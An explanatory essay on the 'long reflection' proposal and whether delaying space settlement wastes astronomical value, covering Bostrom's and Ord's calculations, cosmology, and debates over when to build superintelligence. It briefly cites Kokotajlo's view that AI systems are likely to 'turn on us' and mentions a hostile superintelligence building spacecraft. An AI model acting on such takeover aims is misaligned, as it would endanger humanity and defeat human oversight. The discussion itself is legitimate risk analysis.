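# The cost of delay as an objection to the long reflection, and Toby Ord's reply

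## The objection: what each second of waiting is said to cost

The long reflection is a proposed future period, lasting at least centuries and perhaps far longer, in which people would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. The step its proponents mainly have in mind is settling other stars and galaxies. The philosopher William MacAskill described the idea under that name in two interviews in 2018, and the philosopher Toby Ord made it part of a plan for humanity's future in 2020.

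One objection to the proposal is that waiting would forgo a very great deal of good, because the reachable part of the universe is so big. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so a civilization that spends ten thousand years thinking before it leaves home loses ten thousand years of whatever good it could have done out there. This loss is usually called astronomical waste, after a 2003 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to estimate its size.

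### Where the proposal came from

The case for such a long pause starts from the history of moral error. In *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), their introduction to the first interview, Wiblin and Harris recall that Immanuel Kant was an early advocate of universal democracy but also thought that women had no place in civil society and that some races had more moral worth than others. MacAskill adds the example of Aristotle in a passage that MichaelA reprints in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). Aristotle took morality very seriously but defended slavery on the ground that some people could not have good lives without it. If such good thinkers went so wrong, people today are probably making equally serious mistakes, and humanity would take those mistakes along if it spread to the stars now.

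In January 2018, MacAskill proposed first reducing the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Then perhaps 10 billion people, with far more intelligence and knowledge than anyone has now, would spend 10,000 years debating what matters before moving to the stars or building civilization in any particular way. He compared this to a person thinking a little before choosing a career, and said that 10,000 years is the equivalent of a few minutes when compared with a future of billions of years.

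By September the figure had grown to "a million years or something," which MacAskill suggested in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. He thought it very unlikely that events would go this way. The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, cites "perhaps tens of thousands of years" from a 2019 research agenda at Oxford and "thousands or millions of years" from the writer Wei Dai.

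Ord discusses the long reflection only briefly in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, but he gives it a place in a larger strategy. An existential risk is one that would end humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Ord wants humanity to reach existential security, then carry out the long reflection, and only then set about achieving its potential. Existential security means that existential risk is low and stays low, and whether it stays low matters a good deal for anyone planning to wait. *What is existential security* quotes Ord's illustration that at a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average, whereas if the risk shrank by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be better than 90%. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of reaching the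 end of a 10,000-year reflection.

Ord gives the reflection proper the very ambitious aim of finding a final answer to which future would be best for humanity. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post that goes through the relevant passages, describes how he qualifies this aim. The answer might be the true one, if moral questions have true answers. Failing that, it might be whatever people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If even ideal reflection left some disputes, the aim would be the best available conciliation between the remaining views, which might mean dividing up the galaxies among them. Ord guesses that the reflection would take "centuries (or more)." According to *For A Deep Reflection*, he has since explained that he never meant the idea as an exact proposal.

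### Bostrom's arithmetic

Fifteen years before MacAskill's interviews, Bostrom (2003) asked in *Astronomical Waste* how many people could be living on the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had already estimated that each century of delay loses at least 10⁴⁶ potential lives. His figure assumed that a civilization could put all the lost energy to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing. Bostrom wanted a lower bound, so he based his own estimate on the number of stars instead.

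He took only the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy clusters to which the Milky Way belongs, and allowed it roughly 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion. Engineers had already sketched planet-sized computers that would run on the output of a single star, and one estimate gave such a machine 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain, on a typical estimate, performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. If a computer that does what a brain does also has a mind, the rest is multiplication and division:

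- 10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second = 10⁵⁵ operations per second
- 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain = 10³⁸ minds running at once

If each of those minds lives for a century, then a century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives. A century has a little over three billion seconds, so each second of delay loses about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom gives as roughly 10²⁹.

Bostrom also gives an estimate that counts only biological humans, for the many readers who will doubt that a simulated person is a person. He assumes that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, somewhat more than the Earth's present population. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would forgo over 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives. This is smaller than the first figure by a factor of about a thousand trillion.

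Bostrom argues that if settlement starts one second later than it could have, one second's worth of the population the supercluster could support never gets to live. This doesn't assume that anyone could settle the supercluster today. The supercluster is also far less than humanity might reach. Bostrom limited his estimate to it partly because a larger region is more likely to contain another civilization by the time humans arrive. In 2020 he, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn estimated that 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars are within reach. According to the summary on the EA Forum, those stars could sustain about 10³⁵ biological humans or 10⁵⁸ digital minds over the whole future.

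### What the numbers assume about value

Bostrom needs three assumptions to count the missing lives as a moral loss. The first is that the lives would be worth living. He considers this a weak assumption, because people commonly think that most lives are worth living even now, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could presumably provide decent conditions. The second is that value adds up, so that a happy life counts for no less when many other happy people exist. The third is that the date of a life makes no difference to its worth, which rules out discounting the future simply because it is the future.

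He says the last two can be relaxed somewhat. Even if diversity is part of what makes a world good, and each additional billion people add less and less of it, the conclusion still holds as long as some other significant part of the good keeps adding up. It also holds with some discounting. It doesn't require a utilitarian's idea of a good life either, since someone who cares more about friendship, noble character or beauty than about pleasure can do the same calculation.

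The objection also assumes that people who may never exist count morally. None of the 10²⁹ people exists yet, and none ever will if settlement starts a second late. What philosophers call an impersonal view counts good lives equally whoever has them, including people who will exist only if we act in a certain way. A person-affecting view holds that our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, and that nobody loses anything when a life never begins. Bostrom points out that delay would make hardly anyone in the far future worse off, because any action with large effects on the future also changes which sperm meets which egg, and so which people exist. His calculation therefore applies to the impersonal view. He also argues that people alive today may have their own reasons to want a quick settlement, but those reasons don't depend on the 10²⁹ lives.

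### The case against waiting

If the assumptions hold, we can calculate the loss for each proposed length of the long reflection. The amounts below are Bostrom's rates of loss per century multiplied by the number of centuries.

| Length of delay | Digital lives forgone | Biological lives forgone |
|---|---|---|
| One century (Ord's minimum is several) | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| 10,000 years (MacAskill, January 2018) | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ |
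| 1 million years (MacAskill, September 2018) | 10⁴² | 10²⁷ |

Even in the column with the lower figures, the 10²⁵ lives in the middle row are more than a thousand trillion times the number of people now on Earth. If these are real losses, a decision to reflect for 10,000 years would cause a far greater loss than any decision anyone has ever made.

The objection is forceful because supporters of the long reflection can't easily reject its premises. They want humanity to think for so long because the future is so big, and its size is also why so much is lost with each second of delay. Someone who cared only about the next few generations could dismiss the losses in the table, but would then have little reason to want 10,000 years of reflection. The benefits are also much less definite than the losses. Ord concedes that reflection may never produce agreement. MacAskill hopes that well-informed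 people with that much time would converge on the correct moral view, if one exists, and admits that a failure to converge would make him more doubtful that it does. If they didn't converge, humanity would have borne all the losses of waiting and still have to strike a compromise of a kind it could have struck at the start.

MacAskill addressed the objection early, when Lucas Perry, the host of the September interview, asked whether astronomical waste should affect how long humanity waits. MacAskill agreed that it should, since it is at least plausible that value adds up across people. But he compared the delay with the hundred trillion years before the stars burn out and concluded that even a million years is very little time. Ord argues similarly, estimating that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach.

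### Bostrom's own conclusion

Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying, though he grants that his numbers seem to favor hurrying. A utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible has to consider the chance that settlement never happens, as well as the date on which it begins. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically cause or prevent delays of only years or decades. So a small change in the probability of settlement matters more than any likely change in its timing. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

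That figure follows from a rough calculation. If a settled supercluster would flourish for at least a billion years, it would take at least 10 million years to produce one percent of its total value, so waiting that long for one extra percentage point of safety would break even. The number of lives per second appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the result is the same whether that number is 10²⁹ or 10¹³. Bostrom summarizes his advice to utilitarians in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

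The objection to the long reflection uses Bostrom's numbers but not his conclusion. He is unlikely to have been arguing against the proposal, since nobody had yet made it under that name. The phrase "astronomical waste" has added to the confusion, because many writers use it for what would be lost if humanity died out. The EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste* collects several examples, including Carl Shulman on the waste that would follow if an asteroid wiped out humanity. Astronomical waste in this looser sense is a reason for caution, but Bostrom's term covers only what is lost through delay. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for the looser sense.

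Still, a critic of the long reflection can fairly reply that Bostrom justifies delay by the safety it brings, while Ord's plan puts the reflection after humanity has become safe. By then humanity would already have most of the safety that delay could provide, so every further century seems to be pure waste.

The reply must be that a badly chosen future is also the kind of catastrophe Bostrom wanted to avoid, since his definition of existential risk covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as its extinction. A commenter makes this argument beneath Schubert's *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (2021). Wiser people in the future might see it as an existential disaster if we launched a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains, with the values humanity holds in 2025. Anyone who takes Bostrom's argument seriously should then be willing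 to wait millennia before launching one.

That depends on how much is at stake in getting values right, which MacAskill thinks could be nearly everything. Utilitarians who want to satisfy preferences and those who want to maximize pleasure give much the same advice today, but he finds it plausible that with unlimited technology they would build very different worlds. On Bostrom's terms, a much smaller difference would justify waiting. If a gain of one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, a reflection of 10,000 years needs to raise the expected value of the future by only one part in 100,000 to make up for the delay, and a reflection of a million years by one part in a thousand.

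## Ord's reply: the share lost each year is tiny

In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that although whole galaxies pass out of humanity's reach every year, this does not call for "a grand strategy of haste," a rush to develop intergalactic travel as soon as possible. The relative loss is only about one part in five billion a year, and he writes that "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters."

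The passage is about haste in general and doesn't mention the long reflection, but its argument is easy to extend to it. Galaxies recede at the same rate whether humanity spends a century building better engines or debating ethics, so a year of reflection puts as many of them out of reach as any other year of delay. This assumes that reflection is what delays departure. If humanity needs several centuries to develop the spacecraft anyway, the first centuries of reflection put no additional galaxies out of reach.

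### Where the figure comes from

Ord explains the physics in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), a paper on how far any signal or spacecraft could ever get. Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. If a galaxy is now more than 16.5 billion light years away, the space in between grows too fast for light leaving Earth today to ever reach it. Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe, which holds about 20 billion galaxies.

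The limit for light that leaves next year will be about one light year closer, so the radius shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, and for small changes it shrinks three times as fast:

- 3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) = 1 ÷ 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. The table below shows the losses for longer delays. The figures are Ord's, except for the first row, which multiplies his yearly rate by 10,000.

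| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 0.02% |
| 10 million years | 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 100 million years | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 5 | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 4 in 5 | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but 3 in a billion | 99.9999997% |

By the time shown in the last row, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would remain within reach, because gravity holds them together despite the expansion of the universe. About 30,000 galaxies would move out of reach during MacAskill's 10,000-year reflection, and about 3 million during his million-year version.

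No spacecraft will travel at the speed of light, but this hardly affects the share lost each year. A fleet travelling at 10% of light speed can reach only a thousandth of the volume it could reach at light speed, and it loses about the same fraction of that smaller volume each year. Ord finds that this holds for any speed above about 2% of light speed.

### What a year of waiting has to achieve

According to Ord, a year of delay would be worth it if it increased any one of three things by one part in 5 billion: the speed of spacecraft, humanity's chance of surviving until the launch, or the quality of what civilization goes on to do in each galaxy.

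Any of these can make up for the lost galaxies, because the expected value of the future is roughly the number of galaxies humanity could reach, times the probability that it settles them, times the value it creates in each. If the number of galaxies falls by one part in 5 billion, an equal proportional rise in the probability or the value per galaxy makes up for it. Extra speed increases the number of galaxies directly, and by more than Ord's test needs, since the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed. If a billion years of research took spacecraft from 10% to 11% of light speed, the volume would grow by a third, which would outweigh the 20% lost by waiting.

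Bostrom had already argued that a one-percentage-point increase in the probability of success would be worth a delay of 10 million years. Ord's test of quality extends this argument to improvements in values. The long reflection depends on that extension because it would begin only after existential security. A civilization with a 99% chance of settling the galaxies can gain only about 1% from more safety, however long it waits, but it might still be able to make each galaxy far better.

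The improvement doesn't have to be dramatic either. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research nonprofit Forethought, questions the usual focus on drastic losses of humanity's potential and suggests that more modest improvements to civilization's course might be worth more in expectation than reducing existential risk. Suppose a 10,000-year reflection had one chance in a thousand of making the future 1% better and otherwise changed nothing. The expected gain would be one part in 100,000, which by Ord's arithmetic is five times the loss from the delay. Any chance that reflection makes the future worse would reduce that gain. Still, the example partly answers the complaint that the losses from waiting are definite and the benefits vague.

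The test applies to each year separately, so it doesn't justify waiting forever. If the first thousand years of reflection improved the future by 1%, and each later thousand years added half as much as the one before, the yearly gain would drop below one part in 5 billion after about 16,000 years. Humanity should then leave, even though further reflection would still do some good.

### Why the share matters more than the number of galaxies

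A critic could object that if 30,000 galaxies would have been full of good lives, losing them is equally bad however many other galaxies there are. Ord doesn't deny this, and he calls the absolute losses "beyond normal comprehension." But the gain from better values is also vast in absolute terms, since making 20 billion galaxies 1% better is worth as much as adding 200 million galaxies. The loss from waiting and the gain from better values are fractions of the same total, so the size of the total cancels out, as in Bostrom's comparison, and anyone moved by the size of the loss should also be moved by the size of the gain.

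This reasoning fails when the gain is a fixed amount. If a century of delay only made life on Earth more pleasant for that century, the benefit would be the same whether humanity could reach 20 billion galaxies or 20. It would look very small compared with the absolute loss of 300 galaxies, so haste would be the better choice.

So the reply works for the long reflection only if the settlers take its conclusions with them and keep them. Ord warns that over billions of years a civilization's values could drift until something very different has replaced its original aims. If the conclusions of a 10,000-year reflection survived in only one galaxy in a thousand, those galaxies would have to be better by one part in 500 to make up for the delay. That is a thousand times the improvement the original test requires, but it is still small.

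### If dark energy is changing

Ord's rate also depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. He considers alternatives with different values of w, dark energy's pressure divided by its energy density, which is −1 when the density is constant. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and his results stay roughly the same. If w is above −1/3, there is no limit on which galaxies humanity can reach. If w is below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so a civilization may have much less time and much less reason to be patient.

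There is now some evidence that dark energy does change, largely from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) gives the results that the DESI team announced in 2025. Combined with measurements of the afterglow of the Big Bang, DESI's data favored changing dark energy at 3.1 sigma, a measure of how unlikely a result is to be a fluke. Adding data on exploding stars gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalog. Physicists usually want 5 sigma before they announce a discovery.

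The newest figures are a little weaker. In *DESI DR2 Results IV*, Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) report 2.7 sigma without data from exploding stars and 3.2 with it. *Supernovae Unite* (2026), which merges two large catalogs of exploding stars, finds 2.5 or 3.1 sigma depending on the statistical method, and a Bayesian comparison of the same models only weakly favors change. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another, 20-year survey don't quite fit the standard model either. Cosmologists remain divided. For *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) interviewed Catherine Heymans, Scotland's Astronomer Royal, who is very convinced by the DESI result, and George Efstathiou of Cambridge, who is confident that the team has misinterpreted its data.

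If the effect is real, it probably reduces the loss from waiting. *Supernovae Unite* puts w at about −0.86 today, within the range where Ord expects little to change. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five formulas for how dark energy might vary, and found that the data favor a w that was below −1 in the past and is above it now, which is a move away from the scenario in which everything tears apart. If dark energy goes on weakening, light from Earth will get further than Ord assumed, and humanity will lose a smaller share each year. On the trend in *Supernovae Unite*, w would pass −1/3 in roughly ten billion years, although a formula that fits the past may be a poor guide that far ahead.

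Schilling also describes a worse possibility, in which dark energy fades so much that gravity takes over and the universe collapses. Even then, if the collapse were 20 billion years away, a 10,000-year reflection would use up only one part in two million of the remaining time. The loss might be a few times larger if we include the galaxies that settlers would reach too late because of the delay. Humanity would have to be losing galaxies 5,000 times faster than Ord calculates to lose even 1% of them during such a reflection, and none of these measurements suggests a rate close to that.

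### If other civilizations are expanding

A civilization that waits could lose much more to rivals than to dark energy. Ord mostly sets aliens aside, because he wants to know the most that a civilization could achieve in an otherwise lifeless universe. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors, models "grabby" civilizations that expand very fast, visibly change the regions they control and stop only when they meet one another. The model offers an explanation of why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. Once grabby civilizations have filled space, no empty regions remain where new species can arise, so any species that sees an empty sky must have come early.

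Hanson and his co-authors estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and that humanity could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity could expect only that many instead of 20 billion, the smaller total alone would not strengthen the case against waiting, since the gains from reflection would shrink along with the losses from delay. But the share lost each year would change, because neighbors would stop humanity's expansion long before the growth of space did.

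We can put a rough upper limit on the new rate. If humanity has 200 million years before it meets a neighbor, a year's delay shortens the distance it can cover by at most one part in 200 million. The loss of volume is three times that, or about one part in 67 million. If it has 2 billion years, the loss is one part in 670 million. These rates are roughly 7 to 75 times Ord's. At the higher rate, a 10,000-year reflection would lose 0.015% of the volume, still very little, but a million-year reflection would lose 1.5%. Anyone who proposes to wait that long would need to expect a noticeable improvement in values.

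It is hard to say how much weight this deserves, since nobody has observed a grabby civilization and the model's main evidence for them is how early humanity appeared in the universe's history. The calculation also counts every galaxy that aliens settle as a loss. On the impersonal view it doesn't matter whose lives they are, so a galaxy full of flourishing aliens is no loss, though one that aliens filled with misery would be worse than an empty one.

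### Burning stars and diminishing returns

Stars also use up their fuel while humanity waits. Ord estimates that all the stars in the affectable universe together radiate about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, or roughly 10⁵⁴ joules a year, and that the affectable universe contains about 10⁷⁰ joules in total. Stars therefore radiate about one part in 10¹⁶ of the total energy each year, which is negligible compared with the loss of galaxies.

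Most of that total may be impossible to use, since 69% of it is dark energy and much of the rest is dark matter or very thin gas. But suppose a civilization could use only starlight. According to Ord, stars will radiate less than 0.001% of the total mass over their lifetimes. That sets a ceiling of about 10⁶⁵ joules, of which the stars would burn one part in 80 billion each year. If the true amount is a tenth of the ceiling, the share is one part in 8 billion, which would raise Ord's estimate of the loss from waiting by a bit more than half. A civilization with better technology would lose much less, since matter spiraling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light, far more than a star gets from fusion.

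Bostrom's losses look much larger than Ord's partly because Bostrom treated the lives missing from each second of delay as lost for good. If a civilization is limited by its supply of energy, settlers who arrive 10,000 years late will find nearly all of it still there, and most of those lives will happen later.

Ord's figure also assumes that value is proportional to the number of galaxies. If each additional galaxy adds less value than the one before, the share lost by waiting is smaller. For example, if value grew as the square root of the number of galaxies, a 10,000-year delay would lose 0.0001% of the value instead of 0.0002%. If value grew as the square, the loss would double to 0.0004%.

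Computing is a more extreme case for Ord. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is getting colder, so a civilization might save most of its energy for the distant future. Galaxies sharing one computation would have to combine their results before the expansion of the universe isolated them, in about 150 billion years. A single galaxy that waited until 500 billion years from now could do about as much computation as a billion galaxies could before that deadline. Ord notes that Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned whether waiting helps, and that hardware may never work at such low temperatures. But if the most valuable thing humanity could do were a single project of this kind, the Local Group would be enough, and it will still be within reach after any period of reflection anyone has proposed.

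## Costs of waiting that Ord's figure leaves out

Ord's figure of one part in five billion a year counts only the loss of galaxies that humanity could no longer reach. Someone who is 80 years old or has cancer has a more immediate reason to object to a long delay, because a cure may come too late for them.

### People alive today

Bostrom argued in 2003 that speed matters much more on a person-affecting view than on an impersonal one, because people now living can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. Someone who holds the person-affecting view has to weigh the risk that these people die of old age against the risk that everyone dies in a catastrophe.

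Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the risk of developing superintelligence against the cost of delaying it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will probably die within months. It may make sense to wait for a better surgeon, though not for very long. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because about 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence isn't safe either.

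His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, that chance would have to be below one in three.

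In a more realistic model, people choose when to launch. Safety research reduces the risk each year, while about 2.5% of the people now alive die each year. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by a tenth every year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of research would lower the risk by roughly two more percentage points, but the deaths during that year would cancel this gain, because 2.5% of people would each lose an 81% chance of a very long life.

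Bostrom then adds discounting, a better quality of life after the launch, and the possibility that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. These change the length of the best wait, but it usually stays under 20 years unless the risk starts high and safety research is very slow. He also expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the system to study. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

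He leaves the impersonal view for future work, and it would give a very different answer. If we keep the 50% risk and the rate of progress but count Ord's lost galaxies as the only loss from waiting, the best wait is about 184 years. By then the risk would be around two in a billion.

The paper upset many people who knew Bostrom for his work on existential risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the caveat about the impersonal view "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as just the output of a calculation. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he suspects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

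Readers raised similar complaints when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. Jan Kulveit pointed out that besides years of healthy life, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might deserve some votes in a "moral parliament" of different theories. One reader defended that weighting, noting that most people seem to care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants.

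The most useful criticism of Bostrom's model came from a reader who rebuilt it and changed only one assumption, supposing that people would give up some of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the original model recommends waiting eight months. If people would give up 10% of their life expectancy, which would still leave them about 1,000 years each, the recommended wait grows to 11 years. If they would give up half, it is at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considered. The case for haste therefore depends heavily on giving future people no weight at all, an extreme view that few people hold.

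### A ten-year delay, counted both ways

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a delay about as long as the one Bostrom's model recommends for a 50% risk. The nonprofit, known for its earlier scenario AI 2027, presents the new scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

By Ord's figure, a ten-year delay would put two billionths of the affectable universe out of reach, or 30 to 40 galaxies out of 20 billion. But at 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in that time.

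Deaths count as a cost of the delay only if an earlier superintelligence would have prevented them. A system launched in 2030 would need time to develop treatments, people would need time to make and distribute them, and no lives would be saved if the system killed everyone. Medicine would also continue to advance during the slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, describe an economy that roughly doubles every year while AI stays near the level of top human experts. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, expects such systems to cure many diseases during the pause. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he gives a cure for cancer by 2035 as an example of the kind of result he means.

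Even if all 620 million deaths counted, they would amount to about 7.5% of the world's population. Someone who cares only about people alive today and counts each death equally should therefore accept the delay if it reduces the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 7.5 percentage points. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow the plan, but he thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on us under current conditions. If he is right, the delay is easily worth it. By the same standard, someone who thinks the risk is only 5% should reject the delay, because it could not reduce the risk by 7.5 points.

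### Delaying superintelligence and delaying settlement

All of these deaths come from delaying medicine. The long reflection would instead delay settling other stars and galaxies, which could happen long after people had stopped dying of old age. People with good health and very long lives would lose little if settlers left for distant galaxies a few thousand years later.

Bostrom accepts the main point. He thinks that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years, since most people could still expect to be alive at the end. He adds in the LessWrong discussion that if humanity could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favor a much slower approach to AI. Alexander similarly concludes that in the later stages of the AI 2040 plan, if well-aligned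 AI systems wanted until 2100 to make sure that superintelligence was safe, people should give them the time, because medicine would probably have cured aging by then.

Ord's plan may not let medicine advance before the reflection ends. He thinks humanity should take some bold steps only once it is sufficiently confident of its aims. One of these is "genetically improving our biology," which might include some treatments for aging. If a strict reflection held back such treatments for 10,000 years, about 620 billion people would die at today's rate. The ban would also be very hard to enforce. As one participant in an online debate about the long reflection remarked, governments could hardly fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding anything that let people live past 120. A reflection that respects the interests of living people would have to allow life extension from the start,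 even though a population that no longer ages would be a large and perhaps permanent change.

### Catastrophe during the wait

A civilization that waits could also destroy itself, or suffer a natural disaster, before it expands into space. The table shows humanity's chance of surviving two lengths of reflection at different hypothetical levels of risk, each held constant throughout the wait.

| Existential risk per year | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Chance of surviving 1 million years |
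|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 99% |
| 1 in 5 billion | 99.9998% | 99.98% |

The first row uses the 1% risk per century from Ord's illustration. At that rate, a 10,000-year reflection has a 63% chance of ending in catastrophe. Only 0.0002% of the galaxies are lost in the same period, so the expected loss from catastrophe is about 300,000 times larger. The two losses are equal only in the last row.

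This is why Ord puts existential security first. If humanity started a long reflection at today's level of risk, it would probably never finish. The risk in the second row is close to Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. At that level, a 10,000-year reflection would have to improve the future by about 1% to be worthwhile. That is far more than the one part in 500,000 that Ord's figure alone requires, but still modest if people's present values are seriously mistaken. A million-year reflection would need much lower risk, so people would also have to build defenses against most natural disasters.

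The same consideration shortens the best wait for superintelligence. Bostrom summarizes a 2021 model by D. Binder in which humanity should launch once the yearly improvement in safety no longer exceeds the yearly risk from everything else. In the earlier example, the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Adding a background risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which a successful launch would end, cuts the best wait from 184 years to about 60. Alexander reaches a similar answer without a formula. He thinks the right delay is "decades and not centuries," because the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats keep adding up while alignment work makes AI less dangerous.

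Existential security doesn't fully answer the objection, because settling other stars might be one of the best ways to become secure. A participant in the online debate argued that if most of the remaining dangers are local, a civilization that stays in one place to think is more exposed than one that has spread out. Suppose humanity had two self-sufficient settlements, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction every year, and either could rebuild the other within a century. The chance that at least one would survive 10,000 years would be about 98%, compared with 37% for a single settlement.

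That gain depends on the disasters being independent. Distance protects people from an asteroid and probably from a pandemic, but much less from a hostile superintelligence that can build its own spacecraft. Where distance helps, a few nearby settlements would provide most of the benefit, and humanity could leave the other galaxies alone while it reflected. However, each additional settlement could decide to stop waiting and expand on its own.

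### Making everyone wait

If one group left early, it could fill the galaxies with whatever values it had. Someone would therefore have to stop every group that wanted to leave for as long as the long reflection lasted. Hanson, the economist behind the model of grabby civilizations, thinks this makes the proposal "a spectacularly bad idea."

In a 2021 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson starts from the premise that irreversible change is ordinary. Many people make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades society has changed so much that going back would be enormously expensive, as happened when cities were rebuilt around the car. Preventing changes like this for centuries would take far more power than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Ord hopes to avoid a world government, and guesses that the bare minimum of binding international rules would be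 enough for existential security. Hanson replies that those rules wouldn't be enough for the reflection that follows, and that anything strong enough would deserve the name "world government."

Overcoming Bias also quotes a 2020 critique by Felix Stocker, who expects that the long reflection would require authoritarian institutions to keep individuals and groups from acting in their own interest. Stocker doubts that people could solve moral philosophy "in a vacuum," away from ordinary life. He also wonders why humanity would want to stop if it had managed to philosophize together for 10,000 years.

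Hanson argues that the long reflection might last forever. People who grew up in a static world of discussion would get used to it, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it. Bostrom has similar worries about a pause in AI development, which could leave behind a totalitarian control system or become a permanent ban. He compares it to someone who means to go swimming but balks at the cold water and keeps deciding "not today."

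Waiting forever would forfeit nearly everything Ord wants to preserve. If a 10,000-year reflection had even a 1% chance of never ending, the expected loss would be about 5,000 times the loss from galaxies receding out of reach. Its designers could reduce that chance by having the reflection end on a fixed date unless a large majority voted to extend it, but then it might end before people had reached any conclusions.

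One of several online replies to Hanson's post was that static societies are not unusual. Technology barely changed for tens of thousands of years, and many people today still vote for less change. This suggests that people could tolerate a long reflection, but it also makes it more plausible that they would never end it, as Hanson fears.

A stronger reply is that the reflection only has to prevent changes that are irreversible even in principle, not every change that would be hard to undo. People could go on changing their technology, laws and customs in the meantime. An opponent answered that this is a difference of degree, since with enough money and coordination people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. That seems wrong about space settlement, because once a spacecraft has left at close to the speed of light, nobody can catch it, however much they spend. A ban on such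 launches would leave most of life unaffected and would need much less power than Hanson describes, but it would have to hold everywhere for the whole period.

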